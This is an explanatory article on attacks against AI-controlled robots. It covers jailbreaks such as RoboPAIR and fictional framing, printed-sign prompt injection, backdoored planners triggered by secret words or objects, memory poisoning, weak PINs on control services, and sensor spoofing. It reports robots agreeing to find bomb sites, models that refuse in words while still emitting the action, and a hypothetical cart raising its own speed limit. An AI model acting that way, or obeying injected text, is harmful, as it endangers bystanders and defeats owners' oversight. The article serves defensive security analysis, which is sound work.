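# Security of control planes and sensor interfaces in AI-controlled machines

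## How an AI-controlled machine is put together, from sensor to motor

An AI-controlled machine is a physical system, such as a robot, car, drone or factory arm, whose actions are at least partly planned or generated by a learned model. Developers give general-purpose models safety training so that they decline harmful requests and avoid harmful actions. A household robot with such a model should refuse a request to push someone down the stairs. But an attacker who controls the robot's accounts, radio links, wiring or sensors may be able to move it, or feed it a false picture of the room, without asking the model for anything harmful.

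The parts of the machine that matter most for security are the control plane and the sensor interfaces. The control plane is the set of accounts, interfaces, services and channels through which people and programs command, configure and update the machine. A sensor interface is the path from a physical quantity, such as distance or rotation, through a sensor and its wiring to the data that the software uses. Robots had both long before they had language models. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer development, in which machines that used to take structured goals and fixed commands may now also take in free speech, text in the camera's view, retrieved web pages and messages from other robots. Any of these inputs can end up causing a motor to move.

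### One instruction, followed through the machine

Suppose a four-legged robot the size of a dog stands in a kitchen and its owner says, "Go and wait by the back door." Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) audited one such robot, the Unitree Go2, in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*. The Go2 has a voice module, a camera, a radar that detects obstacles, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), an inertial measurement unit that senses rotation and acceleration, two computers and a low-level motor controller.

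The microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, a converter samples that voltage thousands of times a second, and speech-recognition software turns the samples into text. The model, which may run on the robot or in a data centre, receives the text, recent camera frames and usually a list of things the robot can do. It outputs an item from that list, such as the walking skill, with the back door as the destination.

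Middleware, the software that passes messages between the programs inside a machine, carries this choice to a navigation program. A common example is ROS 2 (the second version of the Robot Operating System), which sends messages over the networking standard DDS. One program publishes a message under a named topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives it. Here the navigation program receives the destination, uses the lidar readings to plan a route around the table, and publishes a stream of walking speeds and directions.

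The motion controller turns each speed into foot positions and joint forces, and repeats the calculation many times a second as the robot's weight shifts. It sends the results over a bus, the shared wiring that carries messages between sensors, controllers and actuators (parts that move or act, such as motors, brakes and valves). A small circuit at each leg joint reads its message from the bus and sets the current in the motor. The inertial unit and the angle sensors in the joints send measurements back to the motion controller, which corrects the next step. The camera and lidar supply a new view to the slower programs above. The motion controller's fast loop keeps the robot upright without the model. It runs inside a slow loop, which includes the model and decides where the robot should go.

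Liu and colleagues write the whole cycle as a chain:

(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

The system takes in the user's task *u*, stored history and memory *m*, and the raw observation *o*. It uses them to produce a structured picture of the world *s*, internal reasoning *h*, a plan *p* and an executable action *a*. The action changes the robot's own state *r* and then the surroundings *x*, which produce the next observation. In the kitchen, *s* might include the robot's position and a door four metres away, and *p* might be to walk to the door, stop and wait. A trust boundary is a point where data passes into a part of the system that relies on it without further proof, and any transfer between these stages can be one. A typical motor circuit acts on any well-formed message with the right address, regardless of which device on the bus sent it.

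Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, sort the same parts into four layers. The physical layer contains the sensors, actuators and power supply. The system layer above it contains the operating system, drivers, buses and middleware. The decision layer comes next and covers perception, planning, control and the learned models. The cloud layer at the top covers updates, remote services and data from the whole fleet. The scheme fits a self-driving car as well as a robot dog. In the car, steering and brakes belong to the physical layer, while online maps and remote diagnostics belong to the cloud layer. Feng and colleagues treat the layers as an aid to analysis, and real products are divided differently. The scheme also puts the model and the motion controller in one layer, although safety training affects only the model.

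### A planner that calls skills, or a model that outputs motion

The robot in the kitchen uses a language model as a planner. Engineers have prepared the robot's skills in advance, and the model writes a short text that names a skill and fills in the details. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead turns images and an instruction directly into robot actions, typically short runs of arm or hand movement. Its skills are stored in the trained network and may work on more than one type of robot. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that tasks it had shown only to the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot during training also worked on Apollo, a humanoid robot from Apptronik.

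The difference matters for security because it affects what an engineer can inspect. A planner's output is readable, so a small program can check that the destination is inside the building before anything moves. Liu and colleagues note that in an end-to-end VLA, the world state, the reasoning and the plan may never appear outside the network. That leaves only the motion to check, and it is hard to infer the task from a few centimetres of arm movement.

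Prepared skills are easier to supervise, but they can perform worse. Vasily Toropov of the data company Toloka tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, both ways on a two-armed robot (*Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, 2026). The model succeeded in 25% of attempts when it chose among ready-made motions from their text descriptions. When it steered the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on a harder test, where a conventional control program managed 30%. Each run cost about $5, and Toropov had to adjust the set-up because the model was slow. Because the tests differed, the size of the gap means little, but direct control did better despite the harder task. Results like that push builders towards direct control, which is harder to check.

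Speed, however, limits what the model can control directly. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (September 2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, collects early trials of the same model, Astra. In the arrangement that worked, Astra set the position of the robot's hand, and conventional software calculated the joint angles. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When an experimenter had it directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds because the model could not produce commands fast enough. A large general model therefore still needs faster software beneath it, and that software needs a way to receive commands.

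### What the machines could do by late 2026

Google DeepMind announced its newest VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) on 10 November 2026. Its best-known trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The machine combined both designs, with a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, keeping track of the overall job while the VLA moved the arms and hands.

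The success rate was 96%. Google did not publish the number of attempts, how long the trial ran or whether the robot kept pace with the line, so the figure is hard to compare with a human worker's. One failure in 25 is a lot for a production line. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, lists the same model's success rates on other tasks as 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored zero on the toolbox and sweeping tasks.

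General language models can also control a robot's whole body, at least in simulation. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models worked inside coding software, writing and running programs to move the robot. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model did five practice runs, kept only its notes and code, and then did ten scored runs in new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

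Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation run, and Astra was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and a part-fitting task at a conveyor. But only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 runs, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. A hijacked humanoid that walks reliably is a physical hazard even if it handles objects poorly. The saved notes and code are part of *m* in the chain above, so anyone who can edit those files can influence how the robot moves in later runs.

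The choice of model changes quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems across many benchmarks, and in November 2026 nine of its top ten were less than three months old. General language models held the first two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. A motor controller or Bluetooth chip stays in a machine for years, so an owner may replace the model several times while these parts, and any faults in them, remain.

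### The other ways in

Speech is only one way to direct the robot in the kitchen. Before it could follow any instruction, its owner had to set it up. On the Go2, setup starts when a nearby phone pairs with the robot over Bluetooth and sends it the home Wi-Fi details. The owner can then steer the robot by hand from the phone app over WebRTC, the technology that carries video calls in a web browser. The maker's cloud service links the robot to its owner's account. USB and serial ports on the body let developers and repair staff connect to the electronics. Huang and colleagues list these debug ports, along with the wireless links, among the parts of the robot that a security review has to cover.

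Other machines can be accessed in additional ways. Many factory robots and warehouse carts offer a settings page to any browser on the local network. Delivery robots and driverless cars often have a remote operator, a person in an office who can guide the vehicle or take over when it gets stuck. Nearly all of these machines have an update service that downloads new software, which can include the AI model and the motor controller's firmware (the software stored in the device itself).

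None of these entrances is a flaw in itself. A robot that nobody could repair or update would soon be useless, and arguably less safe. But the people who design the entrances often don't train the model. Google, for example, makes the software and leaves the robot bodies to partners such as Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. So a laboratory can work carefully on getting a model to refuse harmful requests and still have no say over how the robot pairs with a phone.

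### The words for what a machine checks

What an outsider can do through an entry point depends on what the machine checks there. Authentication checks who or what sent a message. Authorization determines what an authenticated sender may do. For example, a cleaner's account on a warehouse robot should be able to start the brushes but not raise the speed limit.

Data or software has integrity if nobody has altered it without permission. One way to check the integrity of a message is a message authentication code, a short value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key, repeats the computation and compares the results. This method is fast enough for many buses. However, anyone who can check a code can also produce one, so a thief who copies the key from one part can pose as any other part that shares it.

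A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, which creates signatures, and everyone else receives a public key, which can only check them. Signatures suit software updates because a maker can put the public key in a million robots without letting any of their owners sign updates.

Neither a code nor a signature by itself stops replay, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again later so that it passes as new. Old garage-door remotes sent the same signal every time, so a thief who recorded it once could open the door a week later. The usual fix is to put a counter or timestamp inside the protected message and have the receiver reject anything old.

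Root access is full control over a computer's operating system, including the power to change user accounts and their permissions. On a robot's main computer, whoever has it can usually read the stored keys, switch off the checks and replace the model.

### Where safety training acts

Safety training changes what the model outputs for a given input, so between the owner's sentence and the motors it acts only at the model, where words and images go in and a plan or an action comes out. Developers have become good at defending this step. Along with its VLA, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, several hundred prompts that disguise harmful robot tasks as ordinary requests. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids. According to 凤凰网, the general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attempts, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER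 2. The 99.5% score is for Argon, not for the VLA that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz.

Even a perfect score on text checks would leave gaps. Feng and colleagues point out that these checks do not verify whether an action suits the robot's body and surroundings, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. For example, "Carry the pan to the table" is a harmless request, but the movement becomes dangerous if a child runs across the kitchen.

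The other routes mostly miss the model altogether. On a typical machine they run like this:

| Way in | Where it joins the chain | Does the safety-trained model judge the command? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken or typed instruction | The model | Yes |
| Writing in the camera's view | The model, through the camera | Yes, if the model treats it as an instruction |
| Steering by phone app or remote operator | Navigation program or motion controller | Usually not |
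| Bluetooth setup, settings page | Network and machine settings | No |
| Maker's cloud account | Ownership record, relayed app commands | Usually not |
| Update service | Any software, including the model | No |
| Debug port | Operating system or firmware | No |
| Message placed directly on middleware or bus | Motion controller or motor circuit | No |

A designer could also send the app's steering commands through the model, but the joystick would then take seconds to respond, which few people would accept. Commands that enter the chain below the model reach the motors unchecked unless the machine has a separate safety monitor, a simple component that blocks or replaces commands that would take the machine outside set limits.

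Sensor readings need separate treatment because many of them pass through the model. Safety training helps little against false readings, since the request itself is harmless. For example, walking to the back door is reasonable if the readings show a clear floor. Joint angles and rotation measurements, however, go straight to the motion controller, where a false value can make the robot fall before the model produces its next output.

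## What it means to bypass a safety-trained model

An attacker bypasses a model by causing a harmful physical effect through a command the model never evaluates. People often use "bypass" more loosely, for any trick that gets past safety training, but this hides differences that matter to whoever has to repair the machine.

Suppose someone wants a robot dog to knock a man down the stairs. They could persuade the model that controls it, perhaps by presenting the push as a scene in a film. They could deceive the model with a false map that shows an empty landing, so that a brisk walk across it looks harmless. They could go around the model by sending walking speeds directly to the motion controller. Or they could change the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its standing instructions so that it no longer refuses.

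Strictly speaking, an attack bypasses the model only if the command does not pass through it. A persuaded or deceived model still evaluates the command, but incorrectly. An altered model also evaluates it, but is no longer the model its developer trained.

### Persuading the model

Robots that take orders in plain language can be jailbroken, as chatbots can. In 2024 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania automated the attack with a system called RoboPAIR, which Choi describes in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*. An attacking language model writes a request, reads the target's reply and rewrites the request until the target complies. The researchers gave the attacking model a description of the robot's programming interface so that the target's reply would run as code. They also added a judge model to check that the robot could physically carry out the request.

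RoboPAIR achieved a 100% jailbreak rate on three systems within days. The researchers could only send prompts to the Unitree Go2, a robot dog, and read its replies. They could see part of the code of the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, and all the code of Dolphins, a driving model they ran in a simulator. The Go2 searched for places to set off a bomb, and Dolphins accepted instructions to hit pedestrians.

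Later researchers asked for more than a model's consent. POEX, another attack from 2024, counted a jailbreak only if the model produced a plan that the robot's skills could carry out. BadNAVer and PINA turned to robots that navigate by language, and Blindfold (2026) changed the actions while the surrounding text still looked reasonable. Liu and colleagues, who survey this work, note that many jailbreaks fail after the model has agreed, because the robot lacks the skill, cannot reach the object or stops to avoid a collision. They propose measuring plans and physical results separately. For *N* attempts, with *G* as the attacker's goal:

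P-ASR = (attempts in which the plan meets *G*) / *N*

E-ASR = (attempts in which the final state of the world meets *G*) / *N*

If 80 of 100 attempts produce a harmful plan and the robot completes 30 of those plans, P-ASR is 0.8 and E-ASR is 0.3. Counting only the attempts that the model did not refuse measures neither rate and usually overstates how dangerous the robot is.

A jailbreak can shift a robot's choices toward speech and performance instead of making them more dangerous. *Embodied Capability Floor and Action Space Hijack Experiment*, from Failure-First, a research project on how AI-controlled robots fail, gave three very small models jailbreak personas and recorded which robot tools they chose. Speech and performance rose from 27% of choices to as much as 46%. On dangerous prompts, such as an order to crash into a wall, the models chose movement in 9 of 44 answers without a persona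 and in 6 of 44 with the most theatrical one. That difference is too small to mean much, and no real robot acted on any of the choices.

Developers have since fixed many of the older vulnerabilities. Failure-First tried jailbreaks from the 2022–2024 literature on three leading models of late 2025, and at most 1.6% of attempts worked. When the testers presented the harmful request as a structured form to complete, between 24% and 42% of attempts worked, though they made only about twenty per model. Gemini 4 Argon's high score on Google's robot jailbreak prompts therefore suggests mainly that it resists the kinds of wording in that test.

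Fictional framing seems to be a persistent weakness of safety-trained models. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes robots that rejected a direct order to hit someone but complied when the request was rewritten as film dialogue. One commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put an explosive. Barez does not name the models, so it is hard to tell whether the newest ones would do the same.

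### Deceiving the model

Unlike a model persuaded to accept a bad goal, a deceived model still pursues its owner's goal. Liu and colleagues point out that if an attacker forges an object's position or marks a blocked path as clear, the planner can follow the owner's instruction faithfully and still produce the plan the attacker wanted. For example, the robot might swerve around an obstacle that exists only in its data.

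Whether false sensor data deceives the model or bypasses it depends on which part of the machine reads the sensor. A forged rotation reading that makes the robot fall bypasses the model because only the motion controller reads it, even though the attacker sent a measurement and not a command.

### Altering the model

*AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how researchers at Binghamton University altered the language model that plans a fruit-cutting robot's actions. When asked to cut an apple, the model normally writes a short list of steps: find the apple, put it on the board, find the knife, pick it up, cut. The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. When the request contained a secret word, the robot cut a replica of a human hand instead.

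The team planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. In tests reported in *MuTRAP* (2025), the altered planner still completed ordinary tasks at a high rate when the trigger was absent, so an owner who tried the robot for a week would probably not notice the change.

The researchers did this to their own planner. A criminal would first need access to the model somewhere between its developer and the robot, such as at a download site, a supplier or an update server. The researchers have also designed a defence that uses a language model to check for such attacks before the robot moves.

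Liu and colleagues recommend checks that do not rely on observing good behavior from the robot. A buyer can trace the training data, verify the integrity of the weights, compare the model with a trusted version and search for triggers. Retraining the model may not be enough, since at least one attack, INFUSE, is designed to survive later fine-tuning.

An attacker can also change what the model reads before each task without altering its weights. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, poisoning a few of the worked examples in a planner's prompt led it to write defective robot programs under conditions the attacker chose. Poisoning a robot's long-term memory can have a more lasting effect, because the robot can retrieve a false note in many later tasks as if it recorded real experience. Only 2 of the 58 attack studies in the survey deal with worked examples, memories and retrieved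 documents.

### Going round the model

Failure-First provided a small, clear example of bypassing a model in March 2026. Its testers attacked their own PiCar-X, a wheeled hobby robot that used Anthropic's Claude to play SPARK, a companion for a seven-year-old child. The testers asked Claude to run its tools directly, told it that it was now an unrestricted version of itself, and disguised a drive command as homework. Claude refused every time. It replied to the homework request, "That looks like a drive command for me, not homework." It also refused an unsafe request from a tester who claimed to be the owner.

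Other software could also control the robot through a web service on the home network, which was protected by a four-digit PIN. The testers guessed the PIN on the first try because it was the most common one in the world, and the service gave them an access token, a piece of data that proves a login. They used the token to reboot the robot, which went offline for about 30 seconds. Claude received none of the requests in this sequence, which took less than a minute with a script.

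The token also gave access to the robot's standing instructions, which included the child's name, age and details of neurodivergence, and to the record of the child's conversations and information on who was at home. Exposing this information is arguably worse for a family than a reboot of the robot.

The testers showed that a guessed PIN gave them control of the robot's computer while the model's refusals were working. They had already joined the robot's Wi-Fi network, and they could have driven the robot only if its motion tools had been on. A later report from Failure-First describes the test as a complete chain from bypassed credentials to physical actuation, which is too strong because Failure-First reports no movement.

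Failure-First wrote ten more scenarios, set in places such as an operating theatre, a warehouse, a farm and a building site. Nobody carried them out on a machine. The project gave the text descriptions to one very small language model and used the same model to grade the answers. Three runs ended in errors. In five of the other seven, the model helped fully or partly, which the project reports as a 71% success rate, with a confidence interval from 36% to 92%. That figure measures how willing a small chatbot is to discuss such attacks. It does not show whether they would work, because an attack that bypasses the model does not need its help.

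Failure-First calls the whole group of scenarios "infrastructure-mediated bypass", but the label is too broad. Six scenarios bypass the model, three through weak logins on control services and three through unprotected message channels. Two more deceive the model by putting false sensor data on a bus or radio link, such as a forged GPS position, which a stronger PIN would not prevent. Another two hijack updates and can replace the model.

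### Where an attack first gets in

An engineer needs to know where the attacker entered, because that is usually where the repair belongs. Liu and colleagues classify each attack by the first trust boundary that the attacker compromises, however far the damage later spreads. They write an attack as

*A* = ⟨*B*₀, *M*, *P*, *E*⟩

Here *B*₀ is the entry, the first compromised boundary. *M* is the mechanism, meaning the technique the attacker uses there. *P* is the path, a list of the boundaries (*B*₁, …, *B*ₖ) that the effect crosses afterwards, and *E* is the final effect. The survey distinguishes twelve possible entries, from the model's training data to the motor commands. One example of each route looks like this:

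| Example | Entry (*B*₀) | Mechanism (*M*) | Path (*P*) | Effect (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade: RoboPAIR and the robot dog | User's instruction | Automated jailbreak | Plan, then action code | Robot looks for a place to set off a bomb |
| Deceive: a blocked path marked clear | Stored picture of the world | Forged data | Plan, then route | Robot walks into an obstacle |
| Go round: the companion robot | Network control service | Guessed PIN | Operating system | Robot goes offline |
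| Alter: the fruit-cutting robot | Model supply chain | Backdoor | Plan, then arm movement | Knife cuts the model hand |

The fruit-cutting robot shows why the attacker's point of entry matters. The trigger arrives in an ordinary request, but a filter on requests would have to recognise a secret word that could be anything. The attacker got in earlier, while the model was open to tampering, and checks on the model's origin and integrity address that tampering directly.

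Applying the rule still takes judgement. Two careful analysts can label the same attack on an end-to-end VLA differently because the model's inner stages are hidden. The label also depends on where the analyst starts. If a thief learns a PIN by looking over the owner's shoulder, the first mistake was arguably the owner's, but Liu and colleagues count only boundaries at which an attacker acts directly on the system. That choice is sensible for engineers, who can change the login but can do little to stop someone from watching the owner enter a PIN.

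### The argument from bypass

The case for looking beyond the model rests on three premises:

1. Safety training acts only on what the model receives and emits.
2. Many machines also take commands from other sources.
3. Those other sources are often poorly protected.

If all three hold, a well-behaved model does not make a safe machine.

A capable model could do more than answer requests. With access to the robot's logs and cameras and a stop command, it might notice that the robot was moving without its orders and halt it. This useful design is the best objection to the claim about safety training, but it does not refute the premise, because the model would still act through what it received and emitted. Somebody would have to build those connections and give the stop command priority. An attacker who can reboot the computer can also switch off this guard, and a large model may take seconds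 to notice a movement that injures someone in a fraction of a second.

Designers added the other command sources and could remove them. Failure-First itself proposes that every actuator command should provably pass through the model. This is a serious objection, because it means the second premise is true of today's robots but not necessarily of all robots. But some ways into the machine exist so that people can overrule the model. A repair technician needs to move a joint when the model has crashed, and an update has to be able to replace a model that has gone wrong. Even a machine that sent every spoken, typed and joystick command through its model would need a few ways in that did not depend on it.

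Most evidence of poor protection comes from people who looked for flaws and published what they found. IOActive (2026), a security company, discusses an assessment of three consumer robots that found 38 flaws, including critical interfaces that anyone could access without a login. One was a window-cleaning robot whose suction an attacker could turn off from 70 metres away while it was on the glass. Hypershell, the maker of another, replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports. The Unitree Go2 had default logins. These cases cannot show how common such flaws are, because nobody has tested a random sample of robots and people are less likely to publish findings about well-protected ones.

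Academic research does not fill the gap. Of the studies that Liu and colleagues collected, only 6 of 58 on attacks and 2 of 61 on defences cover middleware, networks and outside services. They warn that such counts reflect researchers' interests rather than the danger in use. "Often" is therefore a fair word for cheap consumer robots, but whether it applies to, say, surgical machines is an open question. Either way, a buyer who knows only that the model refuses harmful requests does not know whether the login is secure.

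The model may also be less reliable than the argument implies. Lindahl (2025) reports a study of language models for robots in which every tested model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Safety training can still help, however. If a robot's owner wants to use it to hurt someone, the login won't stop them because they have the password, and the model's refusal may be one of the few things preventing harm. Barez reasonably concludes that robots need safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

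### Cases that strain the definition

Some robots refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway. BadRobot, a 2024 study that jailbroke robots in simulation and in the real world, drew attention to this mismatch. A robot's model may produce both speech and an action for the controller in the same reply, and safety training can change the speech while leaving the action intact. In 173 tests of requests for robot actions, Failure-First counted only 19 outright refusals. In half the tests, the model added a warning or objection but still supplied the action. These were text tests, and the automatic grader wrongly marked 31% of a small set of harmless answers as harmful, so the true share of such replies could be considerably lower.

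When a model refuses a request in its text reply but still emits the action, and the motors carry it out, the attack is persuasion rather than a bypass, because the model received the request and produced the action itself. The persuasion worked on the action but failed on the text. Part of the fault lies in the software that carries out an action attached to a refusal. Designers can fix that part by having the model mark refusals in a form that a program can recognise, and having the software discard any action that comes with one.

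An attacker can also misdirect a robot without touching it, by using a printed sign that the robot reads as an order. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes CHAI, a set of attacks that use printed text for prompt injection, in which a model obeys an outsider's text as an instruction. The attacks reached success rates of up to 95.5% against drones tracking an object, 81.8% against driverless cars and 68.1% against drones choosing a landing place. The drones flew in simulators and most of the driving tests used photographs, but printed signs also misdirected a small robotic car in a university corridor. The models tested were GPT-4o, which is now old, and the open model InternVL.

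An attacker does not need to know what the robot's user has asked for. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows little more than the model's name and cannot test the attack on the robot beforehand. Across ten models, the attacker's signs worked in 70% to 98% of simulated tests. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, they worked more than 80% of the time, including under changed lighting and motion blur.

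In these attacks, the camera worked and the model read the words correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore place the attack's entry point in the meaning of things in the scene, not in the sensor. The model's mistake was to treat a stranger's sign as if it had the user's authority. A printed order is therefore persuasion, and the model has judged whether to follow it. A sign that falsely says a bridge is closed would be deception, since it changes what the model believes but not its goal. The robot can't ignore all writing, either. A driverless car has to obey a real "road closed" sign, so it needs a way to tell which signs have authority over it.

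Suppose a thief steals the owner's login and asks the robot dog to wait outside the back door. The model receives the request, classifies it as harmless and complies. This is not a bypass under the definition, but it is still an attack on the control plane, and under the first-boundary rule the entry point is the account. The only thing the model has wrong is the identity of the person asking, which it has no good way to check. More safety training would not help, because a robot that refused to go outside when its owner asked would be useless to the owner.

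A remote operator who takes over a stuck delivery robot can steer it without the model judging the commands, as many attackers would like to do. If the operator gets the robot safely around a parked van, there is no harmful effect and so no bypass. If the operator misjudges the gap and hits a cyclist, the collision literally meets the definition, although nobody has attacked anything. Liu and colleagues separate security, which concerns deliberate attackers, from safety, which also covers honest mistakes such as this one. In their notation, the collision has an effect *E* but no compromised boundary *B*₀.

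The robot cannot detect that distinction from the steering commands alone. If the company dismisses the operator but forgets to close the account, that person can send the same commands the next morning as an intruder.

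## Who attacks such machines, with what access and to what end

Engineers decide whom they are defending against before they choose defences, because a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another. For example, a dismissed operator whose password still works and a stranger nearby with a radio may both be able to drive the same delivery robot, but closing the old account stops only the operator. Engineers record their decision in a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they have, what they want and which parts of the system the engineers assume are safe.

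### The parts of a threat model

An attacker's position is the access they start with. They may be within radio range, on the local network, logged in to a cloud account, employed by the maker or a supplier, or alone with the machine and able to open it. Position largely determines how many possible attackers there are, because anyone with internet access can try passwords on a cloud account, but only people nearby can reach a Bluetooth chip.

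An attacker who starts with only an ordinary customer's access can sometimes gain more. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a researcher who bought two Shark robot vacuums and copied the digital certificate, a file that proves a device's identity, from one of them. The maker's cloud service gave each certificate far too many permissions, so he could use it to control the other vacuum and could have controlled strangers' machines too. The maker, SharkNinja, fixed the flaw in July 2026.

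Ability is what the attacker can do from a position. An attacker on the network might read, alter, inject or delay messages, while one beside the machine might aim light, sound or radio at a sensor. How much an attacker can do from a given position depends on the machine's design. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, concerns a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone who had joined the robot's own Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. A login check would have left the same person with little more than a Wi-Fi connection.

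An attacker may want to hurt someone, steal, spy, stop the work or use the machine to attack others, and the aim affects which defences help. Unlike a spy, who wants the robot to keep working normally, an extortionist wants it to stop. In 2018 IOActive demonstrated ransomware on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots that disrupted them and disabled the factory reset. Shutting a robot down at any sign of trouble protects bystanders but also helps an extortionist.

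Engineers can easily leave unstated the last part of a threat model, which is what they assume is trustworthy. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) states these assumptions for a wheeled robot that takes its plans from a language model in the cloud. It draws one trust boundary around the robot and another around the on-site server that manages it. The user, the cloud model, an outside camera, web services and the physical surroundings lie outside both. Data crosses these boundaries at six places, and the paper analyzes each using STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats that includes spoofing, tampering and denial of service.

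One paper considers six sources of trouble: someone on the network, a malicious web service, false visual input, a user who causes harm deliberately or by accident, a person who tampers with the hardware, and the language model itself. These can combine. The paper traces three attacks from an outside entry point to unsafe movement, without carrying them out. One succeeds because nothing between the user's words and the motors independently checks what the command means.

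They also explicitly exclude tampering with the model before delivery, attackers who already have privileged access, physical destruction and attackers with the resources of a nation-state. Those limits are reasonable for one study, but a company that copied the analysis would have no defence against a backdoor planted in the model at a supplier. The Binghamton researchers planted a backdoor in the model of their own fruit-cutting robot.

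### Attackers whom cryptography stops, and attackers whom it does not

Cryptographers usually design for an attacker who controls the whole network. This attacker, often called a Dolev–Yao attacker after the computer scientists who described it, can read, alter, replay, delay or discard any message and invent new ones, but cannot guess a secret key. Few real criminals have that much control, but cryptographers assume it so that a system's security does not depend on which router or radio link a real attacker has taken over.

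The Vision 60 lacked that protection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) describes how someone on the local network could intercept and change the messages between operator and robot, disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. Message authentication codes would have stopped the intruder from steering the robot but not from blocking the operator's messages, since cryptography can't guarantee delivery. The robot would still need a rule for what to do when it stops receiving messages from its operator.

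A physical-signal attacker works on the quantity that a sensor measures, before there is any message to protect. Suppose a lidar reads a distance *y*, uses a secret key *k* to compute the authentication code

*t* = MAC(*k*, *y*)

and sends both *y* and *t* to the navigation program. A network attacker who wants the program to accept a false distance *y*′ needs the matching code MAC(*k*, *y*′), and cannot compute it without *k*. An attacker who shines light into the lidar so that it measures *y*′ does not need the key. The lidar computes the correct code for the false distance, and the program's check passes. Encryption, signatures and counters against replay all fail here for the same reason.

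Nagaraja and colleagues also consider an attacker who tampers with the wiring. With temporary unsupervised access to the robot, the attacker inserts a small device between the camera and the main computer, where it can change the picture without any software privileges. The altered picture fails an authentication check if the camera computes the authentication code, but not if the main computer computes it after the picture arrives, because the code will then match the altered picture.

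Attackers who use physical signals usually have to be near the machine, often in its line of sight, and can affect only machines within the signal's range. By contrast, someone who steals a key shared by every robot in a fleet can command all of them from another country.

### When the model is the untrusted part

Nagaraja and colleagues treat the language model as an "untrusted advisor", so the rest of the system never relies on its output being safe or correct. One reason is that outsiders can fool the model. At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, the robot-security company VicOne showed a robot dog running a VLA trained to take a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer and make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reports that when a researcher placed a conference flyer with large, bold words about combat in front of the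 woman's picture, the dog raised its fists. The attack required no equipment other than the flyer. The model was prepared for this stage demonstration, so the result does not show how often a robot on sale would make the same mistake.

An attacker may also have tampered with the model before it was installed. VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* cites GoBA, a 2025 study in which an ordinary object such as a coffee mug triggered planted behaviour in 97% of attempts, while the model did its normal tasks as well as before. If the object appears months after installation, that day's network traffic will show no intrusion.

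A misaligned model pursues an aim that its owner did not choose, with no outsider involved. For example, a warehouse cart trained to maximise deliveries per hour may learn to turn too tightly near people, and to raise its own speed limit if it can change it. Such a model is well placed as an attacker because it is already inside the machine and every other component accepts its commands as genuine.

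An engineer can limit the damage without knowing whether the model has been fooled, has been tampered with or is misaligned. A speed limit outside the model works in all three cases, provided that the model cannot change it. Such limits also make the machine less useful. Limits strict enough to rule out every dangerous movement by a kitchen robot would also stop it from slicing bread.

### One warehouse robot under four threat models

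Take a self-driving cart that carries pallets around a warehouse. It finds its way with a lidar and a camera. A language model turns requests such as "bring the tiles to bay six" into routes, and managers can also direct the cart through a cloud account or a settings page. Its owner could plan for any of these attackers:

| Attacker | Position and ability | Aim | Assumed trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
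| Stranger in the car park | Radio range; can record and send Wi-Fi and Bluetooth messages | Stop the carts or copy the map of the building | Staff, maker, sensors, model |
| Dismissed shift manager | Working cloud account; can give any order the account allows | Steal stock | Robot's software, sensors, encryption |
| Visitor with a lamp | In the aisle; can shine light at the lidar and camera | Cause a collision | Accounts, network, software |
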